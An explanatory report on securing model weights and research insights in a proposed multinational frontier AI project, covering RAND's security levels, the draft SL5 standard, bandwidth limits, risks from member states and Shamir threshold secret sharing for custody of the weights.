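# Security for a frontier AI project run and staffed by many countries

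## The project and its security problem

A multinational AI project is a joint effort by several governments to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The governments would fund and oversee the project, and its staff would come from many countries. The idea goes back to at least 2019, and since 2024 researchers and think tanks have published plans detailed enough to name the members, the builders and the locations of the computers. All of these plans share a security problem, because the project would own some of the most valuable information in the world and give access to people whose home governments may spy on one another.

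### Three designs

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out one plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium that governments set up in the 1960s. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the AGI, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes.

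*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a public institution for the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU and neighbouring states would found it together with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, and universities and companies across Europe would do much of the rest.

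*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The partners would pool money for very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The companies would supply the expertise, and the US government would probably make the final decisions. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better model than CERN, the physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks.

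The plans differ on where to put the computers, which matters for security. Belfield would keep the clusters inside the United States. MacAskill would put half of the computing there and spread the rest among the other founders. *CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the Centre for Future Generations, called for a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs.

### What governments have actually started

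By early December 2026, no group of governments had publicly begun to train a frontier model together. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture in "sovereign" AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that a joint laboratory for frontier models should open in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* explains that the states pool computing time in a public consortium, which owns a non-profit company that hires the researchers and chooses the projects.

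The laboratory is quite close to a CERN for AI in form but not in scale, and working at the frontier is still an ambition. The first phase should mobilise a little over €1 billion, part of it in computing time and engineering help, whereas Petropoulos and colleagues put the need at €30–35 billion over three years. The seven states are also considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, which equals roughly 11,400 processors running around the clock. Private developers were already building clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips in early 2025. The laboratory's first interests, which include models of the physical world and scientific simulation, also differ somewhat from the general-purpose systems that the large companies sell.

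Most other international initiatives of 2026 aim to govern AI or protect it. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes as a body for cooperation and governance. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The US-led San Francisco Declaration of November, reported in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), commits its signatories to protecting AI supply chains from theft. CERN, a multinational body, is however building a model, "Flare", with the French company Mistral.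 According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, it will learn from particle collisions and serve physicists.

### The terms

The two things most worth stealing from a frontier project are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building to steal the weights, but can memorize an insight.

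Information security means keeping a project's models and training methods out of the wrong hands and stopping anyone from tampering with them. It covers buildings and people as well as computers. Belfield counts a project as secure if its physical, personnel and cyber protections are good enough to keep the system from users who might misuse it. MacAskill's draft treaty is stricter. It requires that nobody can steal the models, even with a state-level cyberattack, and that nobody can realistically alter them into unsafe ones. Both definitions concern the finished system. A rival that learned how the project trains its models could build its own, so a project might meet either definition and still lose much of its lead. Elsewhere, Belfield does include technical insights among the things Washington would want to protect.

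Operational security means keeping adversaries from working out secrets that they haven't stolen, using what they can observe of ordinary conduct, travel, talk and routine. If a whole team cancels its holidays in the same month that a data centre's power use jumps, an observer may guess that a large training run has begun.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. Employers try to lower that risk by vetting, which means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see information up to a given classification level. A multinational project could vet its staff, as any employer can, but it could not clear them itself because it would have no government of its own. Clearance can also be much more intrusive than a company's background check. Belfield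 mentions questions about finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and a duty to get approval before travelling to a scientific conference abroad.

### How the problem arises

The reasons for involving many countries are talent and legitimacy. Petropoulos and colleagues make recruiting researchers from around the world one of the four pillars of their proposed institution's mission, and they warn against copying the nationality requirements of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may grow uneasy about helping to develop AGI if the United States alone would end up dominant, and that shared control would bring them in. Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely national or purely corporate one on legitimacy, because several democratically accountable governments would stand behind it. Hiring from a single country to make the project secure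 would therefore defeat much of its purpose.

Each country that joins adds to what the project must defend. It brings people, who have families, property and legal duties at home, and it may bring sites. Belfield warns that a cluster spread over several countries would have worse information security and be harder to monitor, which is partly why he wants the hardware in the United States. But he expects that members might want the trained weights at home, in which case licensed companies or agencies in each country would hold copies.

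A new member also brings its own laws on employment, privacy and official secrets, so a question that a vetting officer must ask in one country may be unlawful in another. Its intelligence service can help catch outside spies, but it also works for a government with its own interest in the project's secrets. MacAskill's plan already takes account of possible disloyalty among members, since it would split the encrypted weights among the founders so that the United States could not take them on its own.

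Joint oversight also makes operational security harder, though its advocates tend to see the openness it requires as a benefit. Belfield points out that partners would have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last, how much computing power it will use and on what data. He likes this because a project that many governments can see into is hard to use for a surprise attack, and some of the same information could reassure rivals. But the schedule is more likely to leak as more ministries receive it.

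The third part of the problem is the project's value to attackers. MacAskill wants it to have a legal or practical monopoly on AGI. Under his proposal, members would need its approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, and its own training runs might be three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Belfield expects capabilities that could change the distribution of power between states, and he says a threatened rival might respond with espionage or cyberattack, among other things. Such rivals would include the most capable state attackers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which concerns a project run by the US government alone, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing such states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help.

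A monopoly gives defenders fewer places to guard, and MacAskill counts easier protection of the weights among its benefits. He would also give well-behaved non-members a share of the profits and cheap, restricted access to the models, so that they have less reason to steal. It is hard to be confident that this would be enough. By his own account, governments that believed AGI was near would see a risk of "total disempowerment" if others got there first, and a share of the profits would do little to ease that fear.

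MacAskill concedes that his project would involve more actors than one run by the United States alone, and that this "could make infosecurity harder". He also claims that its greater government involvement "could lead to better infosecurity" than at private companies under regulation. Together, these statements rank the multinational project as safer than a company's but less safe than a single state's. Belfield ranks the three in the same order.

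Both authors rank the projects by judgement, without measurements, and Belfield adds that the field has no consensus on which kind of project would do best. His historical example partly supports each side. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, but several Americans also spied on the project for the Soviet Union. More important, Belfield's middle ranking depends on his design, in which the US national security community would run all physical, cyber and personnel security. If the sites were spread over nine countries and responsibility for them were divided, exposure would grow and the quality of protection might fall towards that of the weakest site. Neither argument shows that such a project would still be safer than a well-guarded company.

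### What today's AI companies can show

There is no multinational project to study, so the closest evidence comes from the companies that build frontier AI now. They employ researchers from many countries and hold the same kinds of weights and insights that a joint project would. Their experience can show which safeguards slow research, how scientists react to them, and what insiders try to take. It is most relevant to the designs of MacAskill and Belfield, in which such companies would do much of the building, whereas a CERN for AI would have to build its own security staff and habits from scratch.

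A company has one owner and one main legal home. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but answers to an American parent. When a company's head of security withdraws a researcher's access, no foreign government has a vote. In a joint project, the researcher's home state might be a shareholder. MacAskill's draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for certain decisions, such as releasing weights. Staff security is not one of them, so the United States could presumably settle such a dispute with its 52% share. Petropoulos and colleagues would make a director responsible for daily security and place a board of national representatives above the management. They also want rules for suspending or even expelling a member state that transfers technology without permission. We cannot infer from companies' experience whether governments would ever use such rules against one another.

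The companies' record is also an imperfect guide to how well strict security works. In 2024 Belfield judged that none of them reached even the third of RAND's five security levels, and he doubted that any would adopt the highest levels on its own. Staff might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms, leave their own devices outside and do without tools like Slack and Zoom, which would hurt recruitment and slow the research. Some measures may also be unavailable to private employers. In the United States, he notes, a company may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. A theft from a company may therefore reflect the lack of protections that a government-backed project could have imposed. The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of how the project would fare against a state that had made it a priority target.

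MacAskill suspects that top American researchers would put up with arduous security more readily in an international project than in a purely national one. That may be right, but a private company cannot test it. Older joint ventures are a better guide to how governments behave as co-owners. Belfield's example of the F-35 programme is a reasonable place to start, since allied states share the cost and each receives technology according to its tier of membership. The comparison is weaker for theft, because a state that steals the plans of a fighter still has to build the aircraft, while a state that steals model weights needs only enough computers to run them.

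## Weights, research insights and the five security levels

How much protection a project needs depends on who is trying to steal from it. Belfield and several later authors judge this with the framework from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A defence at a given level should stop attackers with the same number.

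### Five grades of attacker

Each grade covers operations up to a certain size. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
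| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or (for an insider) legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Standard operations by leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

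Foreign intelligence services fall into OC4 and OC5, so a multinational project would have to plan for both. OC4 operations are fairly routine for the strongest states, which can run more than 100 a year. RAND estimates the chance that a single operation will succeed, so the overall risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed about 64% of the time.

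The scale simplifies considerably. OC3 combines criminal groups, which have money and tools but no access, with insiders, who have access but far less money. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment. Its analysis of states also mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret. RAND warns that an organisation will find it much harder to protect itself in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. That warning would apply to any country hosting a joint project.

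### What each level requires

RAND defines security levels by the attacks a system can stop. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND's claims are weaker at the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading states, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A project could therefore reach SL5 and still lose its weights to a state that tried hard enough.

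RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to work out which measures each level needs. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts scored how feasible each was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally put the defence against an attack into the lowest level whose corresponding attacker scored above 1 for that attack.

Each level adds to the measures of the one below. SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as multifactor logins, access logs and basic staff training. At SL2 the organisation keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and encrypts them in transit. SL3 is the first level that includes measures against insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. At SL4, hardware limits how fast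 data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and confidential computing protects the weights even while processors are using them. At SL5 the organisation keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except where it serves a model to users, and must protect them as well as the most sensitive US intelligence is protected. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

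In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Opinions about the top two levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A project concerned mainly with attacks by states therefore has to rely on the part of the framework the experts agreed on least.

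### From weights to insights

The 2024 report covers only weights, because they are the most immediately useful thing to steal and are easier to guard than most other targets. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

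*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to research knowledge, including techniques for training a model, improving it after training, and running it more cheaply or more effectively. Such techniques are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year.

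A stolen insight is of little use to a thief without computers, data and engineers, so a criminal gang would rather have the weights. A state with its own frontier developers may gain more from the insights, because it can apply them to every model it builds afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file is one model that will soon be out of date.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, a literature search and 45-minute interviews with eight experts. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten by correspondence. Participants judged, yes or no, whether each type of attack was feasible and whether a defence could counter it. The team combined the answers into five-point scores, compared the strength of attack and defence, and adjusted the security levels where protection looked too weak or needlessly strong.

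The study lists 44 attack vectors, meaning individual techniques that an attacker might combine in one operation. They fall into the same nine categories as in the 2024 report:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence
- access to data or networks by unusual routes, such as eavesdropping
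- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers

Six of the vectors are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it. The participants worried most about human intelligence operations, and the authors' central defence is to divide up knowledge among staff.

These ratings are the judgements of a small group. Only one of the twenty participants is listed as an expert in AI research, so the ratings are probably a better guide to how thieves work than to how much a given safeguard would slow research. The framework describes what it would probably take to keep a particular insight from a particular grade of attacker, but leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth that protection.

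The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, supplement the levels for weights. An organisation can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as a high level for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good security hygiene. ISL3 resembles the practice of defence contractors, and the authors think ISL4 and ISL5 would probably completely change how an organisation works.

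The SL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops prevents a class of attacks, but a laboratory can't apply it to knowledge that its researchers discuss every day. The most valuable insights are also no harder to leak than lesser ones. Workshop participants pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

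### How long would a theft take?

A calculation with invented but plausible numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and stores each as a two-byte number. The weights then take up 2 terabytes, or 2 trillion bytes. Suppose also that the only connection out of the secure area can carry 10 kilobytes a second, and that hardware enforces this limit. Dividing the size by the speed gives the minimum time for a theft:

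- Weights: 2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds, or about 6.3 years.
- A one-kilobyte description of an insight: 1,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 0.1 seconds.

Stealing the weights would take years, giving the guards time to notice and leaving the thief with an obsolete model, but a research insight would be stolen before anyone could react.

The first figure, 6.3 years, depends on several assumptions. A thief who could compress each number to half a byte would need only 1.6 years, but would lose some quality. A thief who could take a quarter of the file from each of four sites holding a copy would also need only 1.6 years. Raising the limit to one megabyte a second would cut the 6.3 years to 23 days.

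A low limit also restricts legitimate work. At about six bytes per English word, 10 kilobytes a second carries some 1,700 words, which roughly 400 people could read at normal speed. That may be enough for a research team reading a model's answers, but it would be far too little for a public service with millions of users. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed strongly about such limits, and each side may be right about a different kind of use. Some thought the limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging.

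A bandwidth limit can protect information that is far larger than anything that needs to leave the building. This usually includes weights but never research insights, which are too small. The limit also applies only to the network connection. A courier who carried out two terabytes on a portable drive every day would move data about 2,300 times as fast as the connection in the example. The limit does restrict how many of the model's legitimate answers get out, but it can't prevent a rival from learning from those that do.

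### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn the highest level into engineering requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe version 0.1 of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as a preliminary draft. It supplements an existing US government catalogue of security controls. They thank contributors including security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former one from Google DeepMind, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

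The task force wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The main case it considers is a company close to fully automating AI research. Such a company could cut its best models off from the internet because most of their value would come from internal research.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to any outside network. Model development, training and internal use take place there. The network may link several sites, but traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

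The weight enclaves are smaller isolated areas inside this network for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A hardware limit on outgoing data, like the one in the example above, would make stealing the weights impractically slow even if every other safeguard failed. The paper leaves the speed open, to be set according to the model's size and the expected attacker. It acknowledges that the method assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. It suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a weaker model carry it out.

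Any larger transfer between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across distant sites might then be impossible, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data during training. The paper mentions, as a speculative solution, synchronising the sites once a day by courier. This limit on transfers is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan to spread the computers among the founding states, unless each site trains or runs its own models.

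Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Researchers would find this very restrictive if it applied everywhere. The wider network is more permissive, and AI systems can run experiments there in confined environments without a full human review of the code. Much of the project's research knowledge would therefore be outside the enclaves, where the bandwidth limit does not protect it.

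The hardware has to remain secure even if an attacker controls the computer around it. The accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) must keep their own encryption keys, deny the host computer access to their memory, encrypt traffic between chips and detect tampering. Current chips don't meet all these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. Current chips also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

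*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and recommends developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all computing with them internally, with only a minimal interface to the outside. The agenda's reason is that existing confidential computing was not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. RAND recommended a similar device in 2024, and the idea is still a proposal.

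The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They would have no wireless devices and no windows unless safety codes require them, and they would be shielded against signals that leak from electronic equipment. Every entrance would have two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind an authorised person.

Two-person rules are the main technical safeguard against a single disloyal employee. At least two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and one of them must hold the highest of the standard's five personnel grades. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure zones. Thiergart and colleagues consider these rules particularly important because private employers can't vet staff well enough to rely on any one person. In a joint project, the two people could come from different countries,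 so no single government could easily direct both.

### What a private body may be unable to achieve

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be unable to meet some parts of SL5. The first is vetting, where they describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance and leave open whether it is good enough. If it isn't, a company would need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or new legislation.

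Equipment is another difficulty. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft's, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The same restriction applies to a US programme for trusted chip manufacturing. A company would also have to certify its own buildings, and the authors aren't sure how much its certificate would be worth compared with a government's.

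Some of the gaps are technical, and a government might not be able to fill them either. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to sabotage a model. The authors don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand a top state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. They are also unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time.

A multinational project would have an advantage over a company, since its sponsors would include governments with the powers and equipment that a company lacks. But the standard's building rules, its best encryption devices and the model for its vetting forms all come from the US government, which would presumably decide what to share with a project it only partly controlled. The draft also leaves open how to screen staff who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices, and they might be the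 majority in a joint project.

### Where developers stand now

No public body certifies that a company has reached a RAND security level, so outsiders have to rely on companies' own documents and informed estimates. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists security first among the areas in which it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness. It defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current policy includes a section on its main security controls.

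Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's recommendations for the industry from its own plans. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry recommendation names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic itself commits to keeping its existing "ASL-3" protections. ASL-3 is a step on the company's own scale of AI Safety Levels, so this isn't a claim to have reached RAND's SL3. Mowshowitz objects that if safety requires SL4 across the industry, Anthropic should aim for at least that itself.

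*responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, gives a reason for the gap. Anthropic apparently believes that the higher steps on its scale may be impossible for one company to reach alone, and cites RAND's conclusion that robust protection against states is not currently possible.

In October 2026 Anthropic marked one of its roadmap goals as complete. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that this goal concerned testing the safeguards against misuse by users, and a company can make good progress on that without making its weights any harder to steal.

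*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the frontier companies as a whole at roughly SL3, which would be enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. That is higher than Belfield's 2024 judgement that none had reached SL3. Both are opinions, so the difference is only weak evidence of progress.

The same article describes a lapse in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Being able to use a model is much less serious than having a copy of its weights, but the breach still casts some doubt on the view that the industry is safely at SL3.

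In March 2026, the task force was still working to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, with help from security staff at the leading companies. A multinational project that hired one of these companies now would probably start with a system that a capable state could break into.

### Would SL5 slow research too much?

The most common objection to the highest levels is that they would do more harm to research than the thefts they prevent. In RAND's 2024 interviews, the most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. For example, some experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

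Research insights make the conflict worse. At ISL5, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, staff could work on the most sensitive insights only at approved sites, would face limits on travel, and might even live on the premises. The experts in that study largely agreed that only strong security would work against top attackers and that it would be very expensive. They disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the expense.

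Thiergart and colleagues reply that nobody has to accept these burdens yet. Their first draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, secure chips and the capacity to vet staff. Chip makers, for instance, have to include security features before they finalise a design, because customers can't add them afterwards. Preparing now lets a company decide later whether to use these measures, a choice it won't have if it waits until the need is urgent. Thiergart and colleagues also expect that engineers can make many of the measures less burdensome in the meantime.

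The reply is convincing about preparation. It doesn't show that research would continue at a tolerable speed once a laboratory had switched to SL5, and no frontier laboratory has tried the switch. Preparing also means paying for shielded buildings that may never need their shielding.

Waiting is also riskier for insights than for weights, because an insight that leaks before the switch stays useful to a rival after the models of that time are obsolete. A multinational project could avoid some of the expense by building new sites to the higher standard from the start, but its members would have to agree on that standard before choosing the sites and ordering the chips.

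## Member states as partners and as threats

In a national AI project, one government has authority over the buildings, the staff and the law, and it can copy the model weights without anyone calling it theft. The weights of a multinational project would belong to all its members, so any member could wrong the others by taking the weights for itself. A member might copy the weights in secret, seize a data centre on its own territory, or leave the project and use what its nationals learned there.

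Disloyalty is a concern for national projects too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a US-only project to have plans for "internal power grabs" as well as stolen weights, and a board with powers granted by Congress. A joint project has no equivalent of Congress above it, so if a member government broke the rules, only the other member governments could respond.

### Theft, copying and seizure

Theft by outsiders is the simplest case politically, because every member wants to stop it and its intelligence service can help. A member that wants to copy the weights covertly is much better placed than an outsider. Its officials attend the meetings, its companies may supply equipment, and some of its nationals work on the models and may come under pressure from home. But it could lose the partnership if the others found out, so access logs and mixed-nationality teams can deter it even where they can't physically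 stop it.

Open seizure is different because the host state no longer cares who notices. It might send soldiers or order the staff to hand over control. Logs and alarms would record the loss but not prevent it. The damage would depend on what the host finds inside the building and how soon it can use it.

A host can also take control by legal means, without entering a site. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. A similar order to a joint project could leave eight governments unable to use a model they had helped pay for.

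A member may also do harm without taking anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a partner could place backdoors, or hidden means of access, in infrastructure that the partners build together. The paper is about rivals such as the United States and China. Its warning also applies to MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" because, although the nine founders are on much better terms, he invites China to join as a non-founding member.

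The hardest case to guard against is a member that leaves and recalls its researchers, because they know how the project trains its models and encryption cannot remove that knowledge. MacAskill lists a ban on citizens working for US-based AI projects among the threats that foreign governments could use in negotiations. Under his plan, a country that trained frontier models without permission would lose its AI-related trade with the members. This could work well as a deterrent against a small country, but it would be weak against the United States. The draft treaty makes enforcement a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States, with 52%, could block any enforcement against itself.

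### The safeguards in "Intelsat for AGI"

Two of MacAskill's safeguards don't depend on a vote of that kind. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each of the nine founders, and at least two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

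Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Half of the computing power would be on US territory, partly because electricity is cheaper there and partly to make the project attractive to the US government. If the other eight founders shared the rest equally, each would host about 6% of the total. No other founder could gain nearly as much computing power by seizing the sites in its territory, although even a small site might hold a complete copy of the weights.

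The plan deals less with covert copying by a smaller founding state. MacAskill describes the project's general information security as protection against states outside it. His draft treaty specifies how computing power is divided but omits the encryption and the kill switches, so negotiators would still have to write those terms.

### How six of nine works

A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using threshold secret sharing to divide custody of the weights. This method splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover it, while any smaller number reveals nothing.

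*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Nine founders with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each would carry 56 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each person a single number.

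For example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders can recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height of 7, with a slope picked at random, say 4. The three holders receive the heights of the line at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone can't determine the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

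With a threshold of six, a curve replaces the line:

q(x) = S + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + a<sub>3</sub>x<sup>3</sup> + a<sub>4</sub>x<sup>4</sup> + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup>

Here S is the secret and the five other coefficients are random. The first founder receives q(1), the second q(2), and so on up to q(9). Six points determine the curve and therefore S, its height at zero, but five points are compatible with every possible value of S. Shamir keeps only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, which makes all those values equally likely. Five founders who pooled their shares would know no more about the secret than someone with no share, and faster computers would not help them.

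The choice of threshold is a compromise between theft, loss and obstruction:

| Shares needed, out of nine | Members who can block | Lost shares tolerated | Stolen shares tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

For storing a key safely, Shamir suggests a bare majority, which would be five of nine. MacAskill's threshold of six protects better against collusion but less well against loss. Requiring all nine would give each founder a veto, and Shamir warns that such vetoes can paralyse a group.

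A threshold of six is politically convenient because the Five Eyes countries, with five shares, could not decrypt the weights unless at least one of the four countries from the chip supply chain agreed. But six founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, which might well reject that arrangement because it would be paying for more than half of the project.

One fix within Shamir's scheme is to give an important member several shares. If the United States held four shares, the others held one each and the threshold rose to nine, decryption would need the United States and any five others. The eight others together would have only eight shares. But the weights would be lost for good if the United States lost or destroyed its shares.

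The project could split either the model itself or a key that encrypts it. Each share is about as long as the secret, so splitting the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would produce nine files of two terabytes each. Encrypting the model once and splitting the key, which might be only 32 bytes long, would be much easier. But a 32-byte share is as easy to smuggle out as a research insight. A thief with six shares would need only one copy of the encrypted file, so the project would still have to guard that file closely.

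When a member leaves, the others can keep the same secret, S, and create new shares by drawing a new random curve through it. Shamir points out that shares from different curves can't be combined, so replacing them regularly also hinders a spy who collects them slowly. The remaining members must destroy their old shares, or the departing member's share could still be used with them. With eight members left and a threshold of six, the project could lose only two shares and still recover the secret.

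### A running model

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them wherever the model runs, because processors need the actual numbers to answer a question or continue training. The state hosting that site doesn't need anyone's share if it can read the weights out of the machines. If all nine founders hosted a running copy, the number of governments needed to obtain the weights would fall from six to one.

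The problem starts before the weights are split, because training produces them whole on a particular cluster. Under MacAskill's plan, the largest clusters would probably be in the United States. The machine that creates the shares also briefly holds the whole secret, as does any machine that later reassembles it. Shamir describes a device for signing company cheques that rebuilds the signing key from the executives' cards and then destroys it. In a joint project, such a device would have to be located in a member state.

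The best response is to use hardware designed to resist tampering by its owner, as the SL5 draft calls for. The founders would send the key only to processors that could prove they were running approved software. This would help considerably against covert copying, because a member could hardly take a processor apart in a jointly staffed building without anyone noticing. It would help much less against open seizure, because the host would have the machines, its best laboratories and plenty of time, and today's commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks.

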